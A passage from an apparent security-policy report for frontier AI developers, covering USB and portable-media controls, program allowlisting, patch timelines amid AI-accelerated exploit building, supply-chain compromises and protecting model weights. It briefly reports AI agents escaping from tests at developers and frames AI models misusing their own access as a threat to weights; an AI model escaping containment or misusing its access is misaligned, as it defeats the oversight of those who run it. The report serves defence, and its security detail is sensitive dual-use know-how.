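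People opened files on 135 of the sticks, or 45%. The first connection came within six minutes, and the median time to connection was 6.9 hours. Finders took 290 sticks, so Tischer and colleagues put the success rate between 45% and 98%. The lower figure is safer to use because the upper one assumes that someone plugged in every stick that disappeared. At the lower rate, an attacker who drops five sticks has about a 95% chance that someone will open a file on at least one, if the finders act independently.

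The campus results may not carry over to a frontier developer, because many of the finders were probably students using their own computers. But the rate was no lower in the car parks, where finders opened files on 32 of 60 sticks, and five of the six car parks were for staff only. Of the finders who answered a survey, 68% said they had wanted to find the owner. A developer can use that motive by giving staff somewhere to hand in lost drives.

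### Two attacks on isolated networks

In 2008, a worm later known as agent.btz spread through US military networks, including classified ones. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that the spread began with an infected flash drive in a laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm relied on a Windows feature that ran programs automatically from a newly connected drive. The Pentagon banned USB drives for more than a year.

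Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the attackers relied on USB sticks and other portable equipment. A flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons let Stuxnet run when someone viewed a stick's contents, even with automatic execution turned off.

Both cases are old and involved state-level attackers. They are good evidence that isolating a network doesn't protect it if people still carry files in, but they don't show how common such attacks are today.

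### How often malware arrives this way now

Portable drives now account for a small share of attacks. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the company's software blocked threats from removable media on 0.24% of the industrial computers it protects, compared with 2.84% for email and 7.61% for the internet. These figures leave out threats the software missed. Industrial sites use portable drives more than most offices do, so the share at an AI developer may be lower.

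Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers break-ins the company investigated in 2025. Attackers first got in through software exploits in 32% of the cases where the company could identify the entry method, and through voice phishing in 11%. The report has no separate category for removable media, so any such cases are presumably among the 13% labelled "other" or the 10% where one group of attackers used a foothold that another had established.

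Honeywell's *Cybersecurity in 2024* reports that 51% of malware attacks are designed for USB devices, up from 9% in the company's 2019 report. But according to SecurityWeek's *Honeywell USB Malware Attacks on Industrial Orgs Becoming More Sophisticated*, the data come from a product that checks USB drives, so they can't show how much of all malware arrives by USB.

None of these sources measures how often insiders copy data onto drives, which is probably the greater danger for a frontier developer. The low infection figures are a reason to spend more on other defences against malware, but they don't justify leaving ports open on a server that holds model weights.

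### What the policy has to settle

NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) covers media use in control MP-7. Under this control, an organisation must choose whether to restrict or prohibit portable media, and specify which types, on which systems and by what means. The control's one fixed rule bans portable storage devices with no identifiable owner.

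NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) helps with the blanks. NIST wrote it for operational technology, the computers that run factories and power plants, but an isolated training cluster has much the same problem. A developer has to decide:

- **who** may use a drive. NIST recommends a ban by default, with permission only for specific people and purposes.
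- **which devices** they may use. These should be drives that the organisation bought, encrypted and recorded in an inventory, and drives from anyone else count as untrusted.
- **which machines** they may connect them to. NIST suggests putting the permitted user, network and purpose on each drive's label.
- **what for**, including whether they may write to the drive or only read from it.
- **who approves exceptions**, and when each one ends.

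Exceptions need the most care. If line managers can approve them, a manager facing a deadline will probably exempt the whole team. The security team should decide on requests, and no one should approve their own.

The policy also has to cover the disposal of drives. NIST's catalogue lists USB media and solid-state drives among the types that ordinary erasure can fail to clear, so some model weights may be recoverable from a USB stick after it is formatted. If the drive was encrypted from the start, destroying the key makes the contents unreadable. Otherwise the developer should destroy the drive.

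### Technical means, from weakest to strongest

| Means | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off automatic execution | Programs that start when someone connects a drive | Files people open, preview flaws, fake keyboards |
| Scanning | Malware the scanner recognises | New malware, fake keyboards, outgoing data |
| Allowing only registered, encrypted drives | Found and personal drives; data exposure if a drive is lost | Insiders with a registered drive, forged identifiers |
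| Blocking storage by software | Most copying to or from drives | Fake keyboards, administrators who lift the block |
| Removing or sealing ports | Almost any device | People with tools and time |

Windows no longer runs programs from a USB drive automatically, so the first measure now mostly involves checking that nobody has turned the feature back on.

Registration can be bypassed because the software usually recognises a drive by the maker, model and serial number that the drive itself reports. An attacker who has seen a registered drive can program another one to report the same details. Drives that prove their identity cryptographically are harder to imitate.

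Sealing USB ports would block many of the hardware keys that staff use to log in, which register as the same broad class of device as a keyboard. On laptops, a developer can block storage devices, allow its own model of hardware key and require the user to approve any new keyboard. Servers rarely need such keys, so the developer can disable their ports in the firmware, fit locks or seal the ports with epoxy, an option NIST mentions.

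An isolated network still needs software updates and data, so someone has to bring files in. A scanning station, a separate computer that checks files on their way in, makes this safer:

1. An engineer takes the supplier's drive to the station, which has no connection to the isolated network.
2. The station scans the files with up-to-date tools and compares each file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with one that the supplier sent by another route.
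3. It copies the approved files to a freshly formatted company drive. The supplier's drive goes no further.
4. The engineer sets the company drive to read-only and takes it to the isolated network.
5. On the way back, the station scans the company drive again and reformats it before anyone uses it elsewhere.

A matching hash shows that nobody changed the file in transit, but it doesn't reveal malware that was already in the supplier's original. The station handles every suspicious drive that enters the building, so the developer should rebuild it often from a clean copy.

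### Letting only approved programs run

A scanner looks for signs of known malware and allows everything else. Attackers can test their malware against commercial scanners and change it until none detects it. Mandiant warns that endpoint security based on malware signatures isn't enough, because attackers continue to misuse legitimate tools and built-in system functions to avoid detection.

With program allowlisting, the operating system runs only programs on an approved list. This blocks even malware that no one has seen before, whether it came from a USB stick, an email or a website. Allowlisting is therefore the best single addition to the measure that the Code lists.

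The list can identify a program in several ways. A hash identifies one exact file, so the developer has to update the list with every new version. A publisher's digital signature covers future versions, but attackers can steal signing keys. Stuxnet's makers signed some of its components with certificates stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. A rule that allows everything in a certain folder is the easiest to maintain but the weakest, because an attacker who can write to the folder can run anything. The list also has to cover libraries, the pieces of code that programs load. Stuxnet used a shortcut flaw to load a library, so a list that covered only main programs would not have blocked it.

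Allowlisting is harder at an AI developer than at a bank. Researchers write and run new Python code all day, and the system checks only whether Python itself is on the list. Malware written as a Python script can therefore run too, as can malicious code inside a software package that a researcher installs.

A developer can start allowlisting on machines where people rarely need new programs, such as finance and support staff's laptops, administrators' workstations and the servers that manage access. For a few weeks, it can only record which programs the allowlist would block, add the legitimate ones, and then enforce the list. Researchers can run experimental code in disposable virtual machines. On clusters that hold weights, the developer can accept only jobs built from reviewed code. The SL5 design by Thiergart and colleagues goes further and requires every program to be tested and signed.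 The developer still needs endpoint detection and response (EDR) to detect misuse of programs on the list.

### Is the measure out of date in the cloud?

If weights never reach laptops and everyone shares files online, most staff don't need USB sticks, and blocking portable storage completely causes little disruption. Infected sticks and fake keyboards still matter, because malware on a laptop can use the engineer's open session to reach the cloud. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, still includes the control MP-7 in three of its sets of requirements, according to FedRAMP's *Media Protection*. This is weak evidence that the control is useful for cloud services, since FedRAMP takes its controls from NIST's catalogue.

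Technicians who repair cloud servers bring portable devices, such as a USB stick with diagnostic software that they may carry from server to server. NIST's assessment guide for contractors that hold sensitive government information includes checking such media for malicious code before use and making sure that maintenance equipment doesn't leave with data on it. A developer that rents its servers can't do this itself, so it needs a contract that requires the cloud company to do it and an independent audit report showing that the company does.

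Controls on portable devices become more important when a network is isolated, because removing the internet connection leaves portable drives as one of the few ways to move data in or out. The SL5 design requires any large transfer to travel on encrypted drives. Each of these drives needs a named custodian and a record of its journey, as NIST's catalogue suggests for media in transport.

Hardware deliveries bring in devices that nobody at the developer has checked. NIST's catalogue suggests wiping new portable drives before first use. Wiping removes infected files but does not fix a reprogrammed controller. A developer that expects state attackers should therefore also buy drives whose controllers accept only signed firmware, and buy them without revealing that it is the customer.

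Travel exposes staff to conference gifts, borrowed chargers and hotel rooms that other people can enter. They should take their own charger and, on riskier trips, a loan laptop that holds nothing sensitive and that IT erases afterwards. A speaker whose host asks for slides on a USB stick can send a link instead, but if the host can only accept a stick, the speaker should leave it behind.

### Phones, personal laptops and visitors

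Phones can also be used as portable drives. Many transfer files by a different protocol from USB sticks, so a rule that blocks only "USB storage" may let an employee copy files to a phone. A phone sharing its mobile connection can also register as a network card, giving the laptop a route to the internet that avoids the company's filters. The block should cover both functions, as well as memory-card slots and wireless file sharing. Wall chargers at every desk remove the most common reason for connecting a phone to a laptop.

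Personal laptops shouldn't store company files or join the work network. Developers can enforce most of this by using device certificates and allowing only managed laptops to log in.

Visitors can present from their own laptops through a screen that has no connection to the work network. They shouldn't plug anything into a company machine, even to print a boarding pass. They should leave phones and laptops in a locker before entering rooms that hold model weights. NIST's catalogue recommends keeping records of visitors' names, times, hosts and purposes. These records help trace a device later found behind a server. The Code also lists regular inspections for unauthorised devices at sites that hold weights.

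### A model policy

A frontier developer could start from this text:

1. Company laptops and desktops do not read from or write to removable storage, including phones and memory cards.
2. Nobody connects removable storage to a machine that holds model weights, except under rule 5.
3. If you find a drive or receive one as a gift, do not plug it in. Give it to the security desk, which will look for the owner.
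4. The head of security or a named deputy may approve an exception for one person, one company drive, one machine and one purpose, for up to 30 days. Nobody approves their own request.
5. Files enter an isolated network only through the scanning station. Weights leave it only on an encrypted company drive, with two people's approval and a named custodian.
6. Visitors and suppliers do not connect devices to our machines. Technicians use drives and tools that we have checked.
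7. Report a lost drive within an hour. We will not punish anyone for reporting promptly.
8. The security team logs every connection, reviews exceptions monthly and checks all registered drives against the inventory every quarter.

The text needs a technical annex specifying how the developer enforces each rule. NIST warns that "simply restating controls does not constitute an organizational policy or procedure".

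### How an assessor would test it

NIST's assessment guide has three methods for media use: examine documents and settings, interview staff, and test the mechanisms. The tests show most quickly whether the developer enforces its policy. With the developer's permission, an assessor could:

- choose ten laptops at random and connect a new USB stick, an external drive, a memory card and a phone to each
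- connect a harmless device that registers as a keyboard and types one line into a text editor
- take a registered drive to a machine where it has no permission to work
- try to run a harmless program that isn't on the allowlist, then the same code as a script and as a library
- ask to see ten drives from the inventory
- compare the ports on a sample of servers with the developer's record of which ones are open

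The assessor should then look for these attempts in the security team's logs. If the laptops blocked all ten sticks but only seven attempts appear, three laptops aren't reporting, and the team wouldn't notice if someone lifted the block on them.

To test machines that hold weights, the assessor can copy a one-terabyte file of random data to a drive under an approved exception, without warning the people on duty. The assessor then records when the alert appeared, when someone responded and how much of the file had been copied by then. If a guard arrives after 25 minutes, the assessor could already have left with the whole file.

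## Patching software before its flaws are exploited

An allowlist restricts a machine to approved programs, but a flaw in one of those programs can let an attacker run code anyway. The fourth objective in Appendix 4.1 of the Code is to reduce the risk of attackers exploiting vulnerabilities and running malicious code. The only measure the European Commission's text lists for this objective is "regular software updates and patch management".

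### The life of a flaw

A typical flaw is a programming mistake that goes unnoticed for years. If a well-meaning researcher finds it, they tell the program's maker privately, and the maker writes a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw. The maker then publishes the patch with a description of the flaw, which usually gets a number in the public CVE catalogue. Attackers can now compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and write an exploit, an input or program that takes advantage of it. The exploit works on every machine without the patch.

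If an attacker finds the flaw first, they have a zero-day, and patching can't stop attacks that begin before a patch exists.

PHP2Shell is a set of critical flaws in the web programming language PHP. Using AI, one researcher found them in a week in code more than ten years old, according to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. A cloud provider detected an attempt to exploit them on October 17, 2026, four days before PHP released a patch. After the flaws became public, the first reported attempts came within 19 minutes, as a Symantec analyst noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026).

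### How fast attackers and defenders move

The published averages measure different things. Mandiant's "time to exploit" is negative when attacks begin before the patch comes out. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier values for this metric. The security company Rapid7 measures how long a published flaw takes to enter the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*, 2026). The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, measures the time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation. SecurityWeek (2026) reports Verizon's figures on how long organisations take to patch fully.

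| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to exploit (Mandiant) | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 | −7 days in 2025 |
| Median time from publication to CISA's catalogue (Rapid7) | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Average time from disclosure to exploitation (Zero Day Clock) | 1 week in 2025 | 1 day in 2026 |
| Median time to patch fully (Verizon) | 32 days in 2024 | 43 days in 2025 |

The first three rows cover only flaws known to have been exploited, which are a small minority. More than 40,000 flaws received CVE numbers in 2025, while CISA's catalogue tracked about 400 newly exploited ones, including around 40 zero-days, according to UK government figures in Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

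The Zero Day Clock puts the share of zero-days far higher, at 73% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026). Its average time to exploit for 2026 is bound to be too low, because it can't yet include flaws disclosed in 2026 that attackers will first exploit in 2027. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) pointed to other doubts about the data. Attackers are clearly getting faster, but the one-day figure applies to a small share of flaws and probably exaggerates attackers' speed even for those.

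Defenders are getting slower at patching: Verizon found that organisations had fully patched only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026) reported that Moody's, using different data, found a median of 87 days to patch an exploited flaw. Exploited flaws started 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen logins for the first time, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Verizon's researchers blamed slow patching more than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), but their data is from 2025, before the models that have caused the most concern.

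### What AI has changed

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to exploit flaws and its ability to find them.

Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It was also the only model tested that had fully completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated network from the UK AI Security Institute, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

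It was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl's code and raised four false alarms.

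Other defenders reported better results with the model. Mozilla rated it as good as an elite security researcher, and Palo Alto Networks said frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI thinks the main practical advantage may be that people spend less time on false alarms, because a model can show that a flaw is real by building a working exploit.

Each flaw that defenders find also means another patch to install. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a surge of urgent updates, as reported in The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Microsoft has since broken its own record for security updates three months in a row.

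Each patch also helps attackers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built eight working exploits without human help. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* reports that all eight took about twelve hours. The first was ready within an hour of the fix appearing in Firefox's public code, 18 days before users could install the fixed version of the browser. In Mandiant's 2020 analysis of 25 flaws, by contrast, attackers took a month or longer to exploit 16 of them.

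Windows was harder because its source code isn't public, but Mythos Preview still turned 8 of 21 patches into exploits that gave full control of a machine. It finished them within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek, whereas Windows patches typically take seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's machines.

Real attackers have started to work in a similar way. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* describes an automated campaign against the print-management software PaperCut. The attacker began building exploits four days after an August advisory and made the first break-in less than four hours later. The campaign reached at least 395 organisations, though the attacker gained full administrative control at only 12. In November, Google reported finding an attacker's server with AI agents set up to compare code before and after patches and prepare exploits.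 Google didn't show that all of the agents' exploits worked.

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos delay this only briefly. Moody's cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that downloadable models trail the most capable models at hacking by four to seven months. On that estimate, downloadable models should match the April version of Mythos Preview by about November 2026.

### From advisory to patched machine

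Suppose an advisory like PHP's arrives at a frontier developer at nine in the morning. The security team could respond like this:

1. It searches the software inventory for every copy of PHP. A good inventory includes firmware, drivers, container images and libraries buried inside other programs.
2. It ranks the affected machines by whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether the internet can reach the machine and what an intruder would gain.
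3. It protects the most exposed machines before patching, by blocking access to the vulnerable page, filtering malicious requests or turning off the feature. If a test exploit is available, the team checks that it no longer works.
4. It looks for signs that someone has already broken in, and copies the contents of memory before a restart erases them. A patch closes the hole but doesn't remove an intruder.
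5. It tests the patch on a few machines that resemble the real ones.
6. It installs the patch on 1% of machines, then 10%, then the rest, and stops if they start to fail. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers without such stages and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.
7. It confirms that each machine is *running* the new version. Many patches take effect only after a restart.

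VPN gateways and routers deserve particular care in the first step because attackers can reach them from the internet and, as Mandiant notes, they usually can't run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to rank flaws in much the same way. Agencies must consider whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the exploited catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. Depending on the answers, agencies must fix the flaw within 3 to 60 days or may wait for the next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The directive doesn't bind AI developers directly, but FedRAMP (2026) requires cloud services in its programme, including any that AI developers sell to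 the US government, to adopt matching rules by December 7.

A frontier developer should give less weight than an ordinary agency to the catalogue. A flaw enters it only after someone has noticed an attack, and a developer with valuable weights may be the first victim. The developer could therefore set tighter deadlines:

| Flaw | Temporary protection | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable from the internet, attacks under way | 1 hour | 24 hours |
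| Reachable from the internet, no known attacks | 4 hours | 3 days |
| On staff laptops | 24 hours | 3 days, including the restart |
| On isolated servers that hold weights | Confirm the isolation within 24 hours | Next planned stop, at most 14 days |

The one-hour deadline is realistic only if someone on duty at night is allowed to switch off a service without asking its owner. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* recommends deciding in advance who has this authority. Its author's team used Claude Code, with some human help, to turn a patch for the website software Drupal into a working exploit in 51 minutes.

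### Ten thousand machines, 80% of them patched

If a flaw affects 10,000 machines and the developer has patched 80% of them when attackers start to exploit it, 2,000 are still exposed. If an attacker has an independent 0.1% chance of getting into each one, the chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.999^2000, or 86%. With no patching it would have been almost 100%, so the first 8,000 patches reduced it by only about 14 percentage points. Patching 90% of the machines would reduce it to 63%, and patching 99% would reduce it to about 10%.

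The last machines to be patched tend to be laptops whose owners keep postponing the restart, servers that nobody remembers, and servers running a job that nobody wants to interrupt. If the developer keeps its weights on 500 servers that are busy training, all 500 may be among the 2,000.

Now suppose that those servers accept connections only from ten fully patched gateways. An attacker who takes over a laptop needs a second way in, such as a different flaw in a gateway. If the chance of finding one is 5%, the chance of reaching the weights is about 4%. On a network where every machine can reach the weights, that chance could be as high as 86%.

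The 5% figure would be far too low if engineers with access to the cluster worked on the exposed laptops, because malware could use their open sessions to reach it. Those engineers' laptops should be among the first to get the patch. Isolating the weights also does not protect the source code, passwords and email on the other machines.

### Patching during a training run

A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks. Engineers have to stop the work on a machine to update its graphics processor (GPU) driver or the core of its operating system. They are also reluctant to change a numerical library during a run, because a slight difference in rounding can make the run harder to reproduce or destabilise it.

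Interruptions to training are normal, though. Meta recorded 466 in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned, for reasons that included firmware upgrades. A team can patch some machines at each restart and keep patched spares ready to swap in.

Fully stopping a training run to patch everything also adds little to its cost. A 60-day run using 20,000 chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $86 million, and a four-hour stop would cost $240,000, or 0.3% of that. This is cheap compared with losing the model, but too expensive to repeat for every minor update.

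A reasonable compromise is to patch flaws that are reachable from outside the cluster at the next restart, and the rest during a planned stop every two weeks. Numerical libraries can stay frozen unless a flaw in them lets an attacker run code. This compromise assumes only trusted code runs inside the cluster. AI agents may break that assumption, since some have escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to update by default and make exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. A training run should also be treated as an exception, with a written reason and an end date.

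### Flaws in machine-learning software

Model files should contain only numbers, but some can also run code when opened. PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, traditionally saves models in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding objects and can include a call to almost any function. Opening a malicious pickle file can therefore give an attacker control of the machine. PyTorch has a restricted loading mode meant to prevent this, but in April 2025 its maintainers disclosed a flaw that let a file run code even in that mode. Safetensors, a newer format, stores a plain description of the data followed by the numbers, with no instructions to execute. A developer can convert outside models to safetensors on a disposable machine and refuse pickle files everywhere else.

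GPU software is attractive to attackers because drivers run with the operating system's highest privileges. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to the GPU. Containers are packaged programs that should stay separate from the rest of the machine, but the flaw let a malicious container with a three-line build file take over the whole machine. This is especially serious on servers that several customers or teams share.

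Orchestration tools distribute jobs across a cluster, so whoever controls one can run code on the whole cluster. For years Ray, a popular orchestration tool, accepted jobs from anyone who could connect to it. Its makers considered this intended behaviour and told users to keep Ray on a trusted network. In 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers were taking over Ray clusters exposed to the internet. Patching would not have helped those users, because the makers had not treated the unrestricted access as a flaw to fix.

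### When the update is the attack

In October 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to many companies' AI models. An earlier compromise of the same tool had led to the breach at Mercor. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the October attack to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a master key to an internal tool. The company removed the file containing the key but never revoked the key. The attacker used it to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories.

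The malicious version of LiteLLM was online for about two hours and had about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably smaller, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malware ran through Python startup hooks. Python runs these hooks whenever it starts, so malware in them can run even when a program never uses LiteLLM.

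A similar attack had reached OpenAI in May through TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages. *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that malware on two employees' devices stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company had to replace them for the second time in about a month. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) said the company had found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data or compromised its production systems or intellectual property. The same campaign compromised packages associated with Mistral AI.

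The attacker had extracted the token from TanStack's own publishing system, so the malicious packages came from the genuine publisher. Checking who published them would not have exposed the attack.

These cases complicate the advice to update quickly. A developer that installed every new release within an hour would have been more likely to install the malicious version of LiteLLM than one that waited three days. It makes sense to hold routine releases for several days in an internal copy of the package library, from which builds fetch exact versions and check their hashes. Security fixes can skip the wait once someone has reviewed the changes.

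If a bad package gets in anyway, the developer has to remove it and revoke every credential that the affected machine could read. The security company CloudSEK warns in Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* that stolen credentials can stay usable for weeks or months.

### Is "regular" patching enough?

A monthly update cycle can leave a published flaw open for weeks, while an exploit takes hours to build. A signatory could argue that a monthly cycle is enough because the objective literally requires only regular updates that reduce risk, but the delay makes that argument weak for a developer whose Security Goal includes defending against professional criminals. Regular patching also doesn't protect against zero-days before their patches arrive, and an update can itself install a malicious package.

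Symantec analyst Dick O'Brien argues that organisations can't solve the problem by patching and should measure how quickly they mitigate a flaw instead of how quickly they patch it. That is right for the first hours, but a filter that blocks one version of an attack may miss the next, so the developer still has to install the patch. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that cost and limited capacity can delay security measures even where fixes exist. A frontier developer has less excuse for such delays than most organisations.

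A developer can check how quickly it responded to PHP2Shell by looking up when it knew which of its machines ran PHP, when it had cut off attackers' access to them, and when the last one was running the patched version. If it didn't know which machines ran PHP until October 28, a week after the patch, buying faster patching tools won't help much until it has an accurate inventory.

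## Protecting model weights from theft, insiders and the models themselves

Appendix 4.1 of the Code covers keeping attackers out of the network. Appendices 4.2 to 4.4 cover attackers who have already got in, insider threats from employees, and AI models that misuse their own access.

Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 cover only "unreleased" weights. As with the American state laws, the sensible reading is all weights the developer hasn't published. The weights of models that only staff can use may be the most tempting to steal. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it.

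### A register of every copy

A model rarely exists as a single copy. A 60-day training run that saves a checkpoint every two hours produces 720. Engineers delete most of these, but they back up the rest, make smaller versions that are cheaper to run, and copy weights to every data centre that serves customers. The European Commission's text therefore lists a secure internal register of all devices and locations that hold weights.

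A useful entry in the register of model weights lists the checkpoint, its location, its owner, who approved the copy and the deadline for deleting it. It should also flag "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters, because an insider can do harm with one without stealing it. The register should also include retired models.

A register of weight copies that people update by hand will be wrong within weeks. It is better for the storage system to add an entry whenever it makes a copy, and for a regular scan to look for files that resemble weights but have no entry. Most of these files will be innocent, such as a checkpoint that a researcher copied for an experiment and forgot, but they would be just as useful to a thief. The register would also help a thief, so few people should be able to read it.

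The next objective in Appendix 4.2 is to prevent unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices, through access management and alerts. Since an alert alone doesn't stop the copying, the storage system should refuse to send weights to any machine that isn't in the register, and raise the alert when someone tries. (Portable drives also need the port controls that servers should have anyway.)

### What encryption protects, and when

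The Code lists encryption with at least 256-bit security for weights in storage and in transit, "as appropriate", with the keys kept on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a chip that can hold a key and release it only if the machine has started with approved software. Someone who steals a disk from such a server or copies a backup gets unreadable data.

A large developer may prefer to keep its master keys in a central service built on dedicated security hardware, because it has thousands of servers and needs to revoke a key everywhere at once. The Code allows this substitute if the signatory justifies it in its Model Report.

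Encrypting model weights for transfer takes more thought than encrypting them for storage. An ordinary encrypted web connection may use a 256-bit cipher, but the two machines often agree on the key by a method with only about 128-bit strength, which falls short of the Code if the Code is read literally. A developer can solve this by encrypting the file before sending it, using a 256-bit key that the destination already holds.

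Attacks on public-key cryptography, including those that quantum computers may make possible, threaten the step in which two machines agree on a key. They don't break AES-256, the usual cipher for stored files, so they are no reason for a signatory to depart from the Code's 256-bit requirement.

Encrypting stored weights doesn't protect them from an intruder who takes over a program that is allowed to decrypt them. Chips can't calculate with encrypted weights, so the weights have to be decrypted at some point. Appendix 4.2 therefore says that signatories should decrypt them only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off.

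Unencrypted weights can end up on disk by accident. When a server runs short of memory, the operating system may move some of the memory's contents to disk (swapping). When a program crashes, it may save everything it held in memory for engineers to examine (a crash dump). Many servers also keep a local copy of a model so that they can restart quickly. On machines that load weights, a developer has to turn off swapping and crash dumps or encrypt the data they save. The local copy has to be encrypted too.

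### Confidential computing

While a model runs, its weights sit decrypted in memory, where an administrator of the machine can normally read them. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. It uses a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the cloud company's staff. Loading a model would work roughly like this:

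1. The server starts the program that runs the model inside the isolated area.
2. The chip signs a statement of which hardware, firmware and program are present. This is called attestation.
3. A key service compares the statement with a list of approved versions.
4. If they match, the service sends the decryption key into the isolated area, and the weights become readable only there.

The protection depends on the approved program. Attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is free of flaws. An engineer who can get a modified program onto the approved list can still take the weights.

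RAND found in 2024 that this technology wasn't ready for production on AI chips. Gekker and colleagues report that the major cloud providers and chipmakers now offer it, and that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring it to the servers that answer customers' requests. But they also describe a large gap between demonstrations and production systems. Chipmakers share no common attestation format, managing keys for thousands of machines is complicated, and a security team can't easily investigate an incident inside an area designed to keep everyone out. Most work so far covers running finished models, although training clusters hold equally sensitive checkpoints.

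The experts Gekker and colleagues surveyed ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among all AI security priorities, but it didn't make their top ten for cost-effectiveness.

Researchers have also published attacks on the technology, including some that infer secrets from side effects such as timing and others that need physical access. TEE.fail, an academic paper published in October 2025, showed that someone who can attach equipment costing under $1,000 to a server's memory could extract the keys behind attestation on recent Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The chipmakers responded that their designs don't aim to stop physical attacks.

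That makes the last objective in Appendix 4.2, on physical access, more important than it looks. The Code lists limiting access to data centres and other sensitive workplaces to people who need to be there, and regularly inspecting these sites for unauthorised people and devices. Inspectors should open a sample of servers and check their components against a record, because a device attached to a memory slot can't be seen from outside the server. If the developer rents the building, its contract must let it carry out these checks or see the results.

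The Code asks for confidential computing only "as appropriate". A signatory that serves a model to customers from rented servers would now need either a good reason not to use it or a plan to adopt it. A signatory could still justify not using it yet for a training run across tens of thousands of chips.

### Few people, and two of them at a time

Appendix 4.3 covers interfaces, the software through which people and programs access the weights. A researcher with a non-hardened interface can open and copy the weight files. A hardened interface lets the researcher run the model, train it further or study its internal calculations, but returns only the results.

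The Code lists four measures for interfaces: authorising only the people and software that need access, reviewing the interface's code, limiting its output, and keeping the number of people with non-hardened access low. The code review is there because an interface can leak more than its designers intended. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models through the ordinary customer interface, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted the features that the attack used.

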